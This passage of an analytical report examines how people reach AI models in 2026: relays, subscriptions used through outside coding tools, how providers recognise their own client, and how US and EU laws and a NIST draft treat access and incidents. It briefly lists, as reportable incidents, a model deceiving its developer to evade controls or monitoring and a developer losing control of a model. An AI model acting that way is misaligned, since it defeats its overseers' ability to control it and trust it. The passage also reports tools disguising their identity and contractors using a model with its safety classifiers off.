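But lifting the bans wouldn't end the market. The relays that Wu and colleagues tested served customers in the United States, who can buy from OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Discounts, stolen accounts and the convenience of a single bill would still attract customers. A company that wanted to distil Claude would still need to hide, because Anthropic's terms forbid that use everywhere.

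Anthropic cites national security for the ban, which also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It argues that distillation lets Chinese labs get around American export limits on advanced chips. If so, opening sales to everyone in China would make distillation easier, at least until Anthropic identified the distillers' accounts. China also regulates AI services, so a foreign provider that lifted its ban might still not be able to sell there legally.

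Zhang and colleagues propose narrower changes. Providers could offer academic prices and sponsored access for research, as far as export rules allow. Where the rules don't allow it, a co-author in a supported country could run the tests. Providers could also offer a simple way to check whether an endpoint serves their model. Researchers who don't need the most capable systems could run open-weight ones themselves. These measures would mostly help academics, who are probably a small share of relay customers but have the most to lose if a model is mislabeled. A programmer in Beijing who wants Claude for everyday work would still have to buy from a relay or use a Chinese model.

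## Subscriptions used through software the provider had not approved

In 2026 Anthropic and Google also acted against customers who had opened accounts under their own names and paid full price. These customers broke the rules only by connecting through software the company hadn't approved.

### One login, two prices

Anthropic charges API customers for every token, while subscribers pay a flat $20, $100 or $200 a month to use the same models, with usage limits that reset every five hours and every week. Subscriptions include Claude Code, Anthropic's client for programmers.

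Suppose the garden tool shop's developer has the $200 plan. When the developer signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic issues a login credential, which Claude Code attaches to each request. The developer then installs OpenCode, a free coding tool that works with several companies' models, and signs in with the same Claude account. As VentureBeat reported in January, OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, so its requests counted towards the flat-rate plan. OpenClaw, a free agent that can run unsupervised day and night, could use the plan too.

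The developer would save a lot of money this way. One programmer estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* puts the figure at $1,000 to $5,800 for an agent running in a loop on the $200 plan.

### Anthropic's rules during 2026

On January 9, Anthropic began rejecting subscription logins from outside software. According to the blog post, programmers woke up to broken automations and an error message, with no announcement. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, explained that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against software posing as its client. Shihipar added that Anthropic was restoring some accounts that abuse filters had banned by mistake.

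Anthropic did not put the restriction plainly in writing until February. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, quotes the new documentation, under which using a subscription login in "any other product, tool, or service" broke the terms. After an outcry, Anthropic called this a clarification and promised not to cancel accounts. Engineer's Codex traces the underlying rule to February 2024 and says Anthropic hadn't enforced it. OpenCode then removed support for Claude plans in February or March (accounts differ), citing legal requests from Anthropic.

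Anthropic told subscribers in an email, reproduced in firloop's *Tell HN*, that from April 4 their plans would no longer cover outside tools, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could keep using these tools with their Claude login if they paid separately for "extra usage". Anthropic offered a credit worth one month's subscription, and refunds for anyone who preferred to leave. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change on Friday evening, the day before it took effect.

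On May 13 Anthropic announced another system, which The Decoder says would have split each subscription in two. A person working in Claude Code would keep the old limits, while automated work and outside apps would use a separate credit of $20 to $200 a month, charged at API rates. According to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), the system started on June 15 and Anthropic suspended it about two hours later.

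In October, Anthropic introduced monthly API credits without reducing what its plans already included. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for individuals on the two Max plans and up to $500 for a team. The $20 Pro plan does not include these credits.

| What a Claude subscriber does | Anthropic's treatment in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Types instructions into Claude Code | Counts towards the plan's limits |
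| Runs Claude from a script with Anthropic's own tools, signed in to the plan | Counts towards the plan's limits |
| Signs in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code on another company's platform | Allowed, on the subscriber's own plan |
| Connects an outside tool with an API key | Charged per token, after any monthly credit |
| Signs in to an outside tool with the plan's login | Outside developers may not offer this |

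Most of this comes from Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, in which Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce the rules without notice. The last row is less settled in practice. According to the June notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside apps still drew on subscribers' plan limits. But in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) showed a warning in Pi, another coding tool, that such use was billed per token. Both could be accurate if the notice covered only apps built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, and Pi connected another way, though few subscribers would know how their tool connects.

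### Google's bans and OpenAI's open door

In mid-February 2026, Google restricted customers who had connected OpenClaw through the login for Antigravity, its coding tool. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others, but accepted that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. Mohan also claimed that proxies accounted for over 90% of the traffic in many cases (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

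"Malicious" is a poor description of the people who appealed on Google's forum after losing access for using OpenClaw. In *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, one subscriber posted a chat in which Google support staff had confirmed that using OpenClaw was fine. Another, in *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, had assumed that Google approved of OpenClaw because it offered a "Sign in with Google" option. Google later announced the automatic reinstatement of all affected accounts.

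Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity. Some users reported losing Gemini's command-line tool as well, and one posted an email stating that Google had disabled their whole account, though the email didn't mention OpenClaw. If Google did disable whole accounts over the use of a coding tool, those users also lost access to their email and photos.

Google's position at the end of the year is less clear than Anthropic's. A commenter in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* quoted Google's notice that outside software may not "piggyback" on the login for the command-line tool. The user who posted *Request for Account Review* had lost access in mid-April after trying OpenCode and was still asking for it back.

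OpenAI welcomed outside tools. Within days of Anthropic's January block, OpenCode creator Dax Raad announced that subscribers to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would be able to use their plans in OpenCode. OpenAI later made similar arrangements with two other tools. It was still encouraging programmers to use its models in other companies' tools in July, when the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, publicly told them how to use an OpenAI model inside Claude Code (冬梅, 2026, *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷*).

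OpenAI had commercial reasons to be permissive. It had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February and was trying to win programmers from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes OpenAI's policy as open "at least for now" and predicts that every provider will eventually move away from unlimited use.

### Load, missing data and safety

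Flat-rate plans depend on most customers using much less than their limit. A commenter in firloop's thread guessed that a typical person uses about 15% of the maximum and that an OpenClaw user can use six to eight times as much as a human subscriber.

Suppose a provider sells 100 plans at $100 a month each, and a customer who used the full limit would cost it $400 a month. If every customer uses 15% of the limit, each costs $60, so the provider earns $10,000 and spends $6,000. If 14 customers then connect agents that use 90% of the limit, each of those customers costs $360, total spending rises to $10,200, and the provider loses money. It could recover the loss by raising the price for the other 86 customers, whose use has not changed.

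Another commenter replied that the provider already has hard limits and can lower them if they are too generous. Claude Code can also run in a loop all night, so the load depends on what the customer does, not on whose software they use. This is a good objection to restricting which software customers use, but it doesn't remove the pricing problem, since lower limits would also stop a person who works intensively for one afternoon a week.

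Anthropic's later decisions suggest that a shortage of computing power was only part of the explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that on May 6 the company took over the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) says that a week later, on the day the company announced separate charges for outside tools, it raised weekly limits by 50%, but only in Claude Code. Anthropic could answer that agents use more of a higher limit than people do, but it was still using its new capacity to make its own client more attractive.

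Shihipar gave a different reason for the January block, saying that outside tools cause bugs and odd usage patterns that Anthropic can't diagnose, and that users then blame Claude. These problems are a real nuisance for a support team, but Anthropic accepts them from API customers, who may use OpenCode as much as they like.

The restriction appears to do little to prevent misuse, because Anthropic will answer the same request from the same copy of OpenClaw if the customer pays by the token through the API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, covers its apps, the API, cloud platforms and resellers, and Anthropic can monitor requests on its own servers whichever client sent them. OpenClaw does have security problems, since it can run commands and read files on the user's computer, but VentureBeat notes that Google presented its restrictions as a matter of load, not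 security.

Two parts of the case do concern security. Anthropic forbids outside developers to collect or store its customers' logins, and a company holding thousands of them would be an obvious target for theft. Checks on the client may also hinder relays that resell subscriptions as API access, which fits Mohan's remark about proxies. But relay operators have far more to gain from defeating the checks than programmers who prefer OpenCode's layout, so the checks may mostly stop the programmers.

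Most of the dispute is therefore about money. A company may sell a cheap plan for one purpose and charge more for another, as long as it doesn't describe the price difference as protection from harm.

### The critics' complaints

The most clearly justified complaint is the lack of notice. Anthropic could point to an old clause in its terms, but it had tolerated outside tools for so long that people built working systems on them. Giving a month's warning would have used some of Anthropic's computing time, but customers would have avoided a morning of broken software. In April it gave some notice and offered refunds, which was better, but the notice was hardly long enough for a business to test a replacement.

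A developer quoted by VentureBeat called the January block the gentlest crackdown possible, since Anthropic had mostly sent an error message when it could have closed accounts or charged API prices for past use. That description fits the customers who only got the message, but not those whom the filters banned by mistake.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of locking customers in. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". A programmer who likes Claude's answers but prefers OpenCode's interface has to give up one of them or pay API prices, which The Next Web (2026) estimated could be up to 50 times some users' previous bills. Invidious Musings argues that the block lets Claude Code keep users despite faults that would otherwise drive them away.

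But a programmer can switch to Codex in an afternoon, and many said they would. The programmer George Hotz had warned Anthropic in January that it would drive people to other model providers, not to Claude Code. Anthropic's retreat in June and its new credits in October suggest that the threat of programmers switching had some effect.

Cheap access through several clients also helps outsiders find out what a model can do. In July a developer known as Theo observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some tasks in Claude Code than in Codex. People who can use a model in only one client can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the software around it. Outsiders can still compare Claude across clients through the API, but the subscription rule makes this more expensive.

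Anthropic has sometimes cut off competitors' API access too. In August 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's access, which OpenAI had reportedly used to compare Claude with its own models, including on safety tests. In January 2026 staff at xAI, another competitor, reportedly lost access to the Claude models they had been using through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. But competitors also have the skill to find faults in Claude and a reason to publish them.

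### Recognising the approved client

A client usually includes its name in its requests. The name is useful for statistics, but it is weak proof of which software sent the request, because other software on the customer's computer can send the same name.

A provider can also check whether requests match what its own client normally sends, including their structure, the instructions that come with them, and how many arrive in an hour. None of these signs is conclusive, because the official client changes with each update and people configure it differently. A customer with an unusual setup may look like someone using forbidden software. When the makers of outside tools adapt, the provider has to change its checks and risk new mistakes.

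A stronger approach is to check that requests come from a genuine copy of the client, as Google's App Check does. This suits phones better than programmers' computers, whose owners expect to be able to change any software they like. It also requires the maker of the device or its operating system to vouch for the app.

Even a perfect check would only show which client sent the request. Claude Code has a mode in which a script gives it one instruction and collects the answer, so the approved client may be running with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic allows this on its plans. Its consumer terms forbid automated access unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. A provider that wants to limit subscriptions to human use can't enforce that rule by recognising the client alone.

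The approved client can also be used with another provider's model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes programmers doing this to save money. In August Anthropic suspended the account of a developer who had published such a setup, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the setup was the reason. Sottiaux publicly questioned the suspension, and Cherny replied.

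### Banning, charging or connecting

Banning unapproved software is the quickest way to reduce load, and Anthropic and Google could each do so from their own servers. But they had to keep detecting the banned software, they punished some people who had broken no rule, and they gave OpenAI a chance to win the customers they turned away.

A separate price lets people keep their tools and makes heavy users pay for what they use. The garden shop's developer can create an API key for OpenCode, set a spending limit, and work without fear of losing the account. The October credits cover part of the cost. 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) gives a price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a $100 credit buys five million, before counting the input. That is plenty for occasional jobs, but an agent that works all night could use it up quickly.

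Separate pricing doesn't end the detection problem, because the provider must still identify the client to know which rate applies. A larger price difference lets customers save more by disguising one program as another. Theo Browne, whose team makes the coding app T3 Code, estimated that the May plan would have raised the effective price of automated use 25-fold.

With an official connection, each outside tool has its own identity and sends the customer to the provider's page to sign in. The provider can see which tool is causing errors or excessive load and limit that tool without suspending the people who use it. The customer can see that the provider has approved the connection, which would have helped the OpenClaw user who trusted a sign-in button. The provider still has to pay for the extra load or set lower limits for agents, and still decides which tools may connect.

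nurguteszeug's *T3 Code* (2026) describes an app of the same name that puts one window in front of Claude Code and Codex, so a customer can use both subscriptions without learning two interfaces. The app runs the providers' own clients behind that window. This compromise fits Anthropic's rule about unmodified copies, but it limits the app to what those clients allow.

A commenter in firloop's thread suggested a limit that ignores the client. Round-the-clock use would count more heavily towards the plan's allowance than the same amount of work done in a few busy hours. An OpenClaw user and someone running Claude Code in an overnight loop would then face the same penalty. If load were the provider's only concern, this would be better than a list of approved software, though customers might find the limits harder to predict.

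### When the approver profits from refusing

A provider has a commercial interest in which client its subscribers use when it sells one of the competing products. Each outside tool that Anthropic blocks leaves its customers with one less alternative to Claude Code. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by December 2025, the month before the block. By contrast, Google lost nothing worth keeping when it stopped map keys from giving access to Gemini, and Anthropic had no reason to want contractors using Mythos Preview.

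This makes it the hardest case for a rule that people may reach a model only through approved interfaces. The rule doesn't specify acceptable reasons for refusing approval, so a provider can use it against both an unmonitored test page and a popular competitor to its own app. The provider can also cite load, bugs and security together as reasons, and outsiders can't check how much each one mattered because the usage records are on the provider's servers.

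Controlled access generally carries the risk that one company decides what to approve, but in this case customers have some protection as long as another company offers a comparable model on easier terms. OpenAI's policy gave programmers that alternative in 2026. If Axios is right that all providers face the same costs, this protection may not last.

A provider could make its decisions easier to trust by publishing the conditions an outside client has to meet, such as a maximum request rate, accurate identification and a secure sign-in, and approving any client that meets them. Under such a policy, Anthropic could still charge agents more, but to refuse OpenCode a connection it would have to name the condition OpenCode failed to meet. Competing with Claude Code would not be a valid reason for refusal.

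## What laws and official codes say about access

Anthropic and Google relied on their own terms of service when they shut out coding tools such as OpenCode and OpenClaw. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models, but their rules mostly concern releasing a model, protecting its weights and reporting serious harm. A developer could comply with most of these rules even if it had lost track of several routes to its model.

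### Deployment in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outside party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing the model mainly so the outside party can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

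The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, covering the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The act doesn't require a list of interfaces, so a developer that offers a public API and has left a test page open can describe the API's rules accurately without mentioning the page.

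The act doesn't make clear whether leaving such a page open is itself deployment. This matters most for an unreleased model, because if an oversight counts, the developer has broken the law by failing to publish a report on a release it didn't know it had made. A court might therefore decide that deployment has to be deliberate. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most would allow "deploy" to be read more broadly than public or commercial release. That reading helps to bring a company's internal tools under the law, but it doesn't resolve whether access that nobody meant to give counts as deployment.

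The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of deployment. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The act therefore didn't apply to any of the cases from 2026.

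### Which incidents developers must report

Both state laws require frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

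The list does not include using a model without permission. The first item concerns weights, which both laws define as numerical parameters, and it isn't clear that someone who only sends questions and reads the answers has accessed them. Even stealing all the weights wouldn't trigger a report under this item until someone was hurt.

Unauthorised use could qualify under the second item only in extreme cases. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. If an intruder used a restricted model to attack a bank, directed every step, and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition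 because a human supervised it. The developer would have had to report the attack if the intruder had left the model to work alone.

According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This keeps a state office from being overwhelmed by reports of every shared password, but it also means that regulators don't hear about near misses, which could teach them how access goes wrong before anyone is harmed. A narrower reporting duty could cover only outsiders' use of the few models that developers have restricted because of dangerous abilities.

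California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both laws require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened already. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

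### When a company's promises become binding

Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights, but neither law requires it to cover interfaces. If a company's framework promises to check every user's permission for each model, the company has to keep that promise. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

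This could give regulators a way to act on careless access without any new law. But a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. The penalties are also small for firms of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the large category.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule by announcing that its safeguards covered all traffic when it knew of a platform where they didn't. If it had overlooked the platform, it could rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

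### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Both terms describe what people do with a system, not how they reach it. For example, a stranger who asks the garden shop's chatbot about a parcel through the forgotten test page is using it for its intended purpose, even though the shop didn't intend people to reach it that way.

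The act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The act doesn't define what "adequate" means for an API key or a contractor's account.

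The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 for companies that choose to sign it, gives more detail. Its chapter on safety and security lists staged access as one possible safeguard, for example opening an API to vetted users first. Under the code, signatories should also protect the interfaces through which people or software could reach unreleased weights. This is close to a rule about routes of access, but its purpose is to keep the weights from leaking, which doesn't happen when someone gets only answers from a model.

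*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But each company sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks it can accept, so it may treat its internal systems as safer than public ones and protect them less.

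Kwon and Casper wrote in January, before the EU amended the act in July 2026. The amendment added a ban on nudification systems that applies whichever route people use, because it covers a system's output and not its interface. That works for a few outputs that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to want, but such a ban would be much harder to write for a dual-use ability such as hacking.

### Models used inside the company

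Employees reach models through internal tools, which often have fewer safeguards than the public product. Kwon and Casper give the example of the "helpful-only" models developers use in research, which comply with any request. Some staff can also rewrite a model's system prompt or connect it to the company's own code and servers. Kwon and Casper find that several laws leave it unclear whether they cover models used internally, so a company may be able to avoid duties it would have if it sold the same model.

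SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". If a developer gives a new model to 20 engineers in March and 300 in May, and the whole company depends on it by August, neither law specifies when the review was due, so the company can choose the date.

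In Europe, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under one of the act's explanatory passages, however, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most models that companies use internally under the act. They also think the act's exemption for scientific research shouldn't cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development. Both readings are sensible but untested.

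The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, has a larger gap. It would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know which companies to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register their names, addresses, major owners and contact people. An official would then know whom to call, but not which systems to ask about.

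The platforms where about 50,000 outside workers used Anthropic's models fit none of these categories well. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and these workers were from other companies. SB 53 doesn't treat their access as deployment either, since they were helping to develop the models. The most sensible term for it is internal use, which the act never defines. Large developers must regularly send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, so there may have been nothing about them to summarise.

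Kwon and Casper describe two ways to make a law's scope clearer. The law could apply when a system does work the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Alternatively, it could apply once a system's total computing use passes a fixed amount. The first approach follows the risk more closely, but it depends on companies knowing what their systems are doing and reporting it truthfully, and Anthropic hadn't realised that its classifiers were off. The second might have covered the platforms anyway, because 133 million exchanges would have shown up in the computing total, but it would also cover many harmless systems.

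### NIST's distinction between access and use

The American standards agency NIST treats the subject most directly, but its guidance is voluntary and still a draft. The latest version appears to be the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It defines unauthorised access as a breach of a system by someone who has no permission to use any part of it, and unauthorised use as misuse by someone with legitimate access, such as jailbreaking a model or violating its terms.

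The distinction between unauthorised access and unauthorised use works well for simple cases. A burglar who copies a model's weights has gained unauthorised access, and a paying customer who tricks a chatbot into writing malware is engaged in unauthorised use. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview are harder to classify, because they had permission to use some of Anthropic's models but not that one. If "the system" means Anthropic's whole platform, they misused legitimate access, but if it means Mythos Preview, they gained unauthorised access. The draft's glossary favours the second reading, because it counts getting past security measures to use a model's capabilities as unauthorised access.

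NIST's advice depends on whether the problem is labelled unauthorised access or misuse. To prevent unauthorised access, NIST recommends assessing the threat from insiders and hiring testers to try to break in. If a developer relies on secrecy to prevent a model's misuse, NIST recommends adjusting or halting development until the risk is under control. To detect misuse, it recommends that developers monitor their APIs, hosting platforms and other distribution channels, and document how they monitor each one. This comes close to requiring an inventory, because a company can't monitor each channel without a list of them. But the list would cover the ways a company distributes a model, so it wouldn't include a key that a contractor obtained through a flaw.

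NIST's most useful advice, given in an appendix, is about preventing misuse by employees and contractors. For models that pose severe risks, it suggests that developers restrict access to a subset of employees, log what they do, require several people to be present, and keep the usual safeguards on for everyone. Anthropic's feedback platforms would not have met the requirement to keep safeguards on. NIST also suggests that testers try to misuse a model at each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights themselves. These tests would show a developer how much it depends on blocking each kind of access.

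### Three situations under each text

None of these texts requires anyone to report the three situations in the table, except possibly the EU's Code in the first.

| Situation | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU rules | NIST's voluntary draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors use a restricted model | Prevention depends on the developer's framework; no report without serious harm | The developer must manage the risk; unclear whether the breach was serious enough to report | The developer should limit and log contractors' access |
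| An old website key gains access to a model | No specific duty to prevent it; no report without serious harm | The provider's cybersecurity duty may apply, but there is no clear rule on keys | The provider should monitor its API for misuse |
| A hobbyist's model server is open to everyone | No duty on the hobbyist | Probably no duty on the hobbyist, who isn't supplying anything commercially | Many of the models are too small for the draft to cover |

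SB 53 was in force when the contractors used Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Anthropic trained that model with enough computing power for the act to apply, it had to follow its own framework, but it had no duty to report the incident because the contractors hadn't hurt anyone. The vendors had no duties under the act because they hadn't trained a frontier model. If the incident had been reportable and Anthropic learned of it around April 21, California's deadline would have fallen in early May. New York's rule would have allowed three days if it had applied. Anthropic published its account on August 14.

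Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have to decide whether this was a "serious" breach, and lawyers could reasonably disagree. Nobody took the weights or customer data, which suggests that it wasn't, but the contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without its biological weapons classifiers. The Code would matter only if the AI Act covered the model at the time, which depends partly on whether Anthropic had supplied it to anyone in the EU.

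The state laws gave Google no specific duty to keep its old map keys from working for Gemini. Thieves charged $82,314 to one customer, about one twelve-thousandth of the amount that counts as catastrophic. The thieves may not have had unauthorised access in NIST's sense, since website owners had published the keys on Google's advice and Google's servers accepted them. The website owners had no duties under the AI rules, but they may have had some under data protection law if a key exposed customers' files, as it did at the language app ELSA Speak. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, whether or not AI was involved.

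These rules are least likely to cover a hobbyist with an open Ollama server. Most such servers run small models. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. NIST's draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Even if the model were large enough, the state laws would apply to the company that trained it, not to the hobbyist. The company would have to provide a transparency report when it released the weights, but it wouldn't have to look for open servers afterwards.

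In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on handling AI incidents. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work (SI stands for "super intelligence").

### Requiring providers to identify their customers

Governments could also require providers to know who is using their services, as banks must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The rule would have covered someone who rents servers to train or run a model, but not someone who only buys a model's answers through an API. In the Remote Access Security Act, US lawmakers proposed extending export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. Requiring AI providers to verify who uses their models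 would go further than either proposal.

The best argument for a legal duty to check customers' identities is that it would apply to every provider. A company that checks passports voluntarily may lose customers to one that asks only for an email address. A provider that knows who its customers are can also stop a banned person from opening a new account and give police a lead if a crime occurs.

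Privacy is the most serious objection. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a provider that links those conversations to identity documents creates a record that thieves and governments would want. A dissident may have good reason not to give a name. The provider could keep the documents separate from the conversations by having another company check identities and return only a yes or no, but that company would then hold a large collection of passports.

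Cost would be a bigger problem for small firms. Suppose a start-up gets 10,000 sign-ups a month for a free trial, 200 of them later pay $20, and an identity check costs $1. Checking everyone at sign-up would cost $10,000, more than the $4,000 the start-up would earn. Checking only the people who pay would cost $200, but it would leave the free trial open to anyone.

A law would also have to specify whose identity must be checked. When the garden shop buys access to a model, the provider can identify the shop, but the shop's visitors write the questions. If the shop had to check them too, customers would have to show identification to ask about a parcel. Without that check, a relay could register as an ordinary business and keep reselling access to people the provider had never checked.

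Identity checks would have done little in any of the three situations. The vendors had already vetted the contractors, the people who used the map keys appeared to be Google's existing customers, and the hobbyist's server has no sign-up page. Checks are better suited to stopping fraudulent accounts and limiting dangerous abilities to approved users, an approach that NIST's draft also suggests.

Basing exemptions on what a model can do would make more sense than exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its heavier duties, because a small company can also sell access to a dangerous model. A two-person firm that sells advanced hacking help has as much reason to check its customers as Anthropic does, while a garden shop has almost none.
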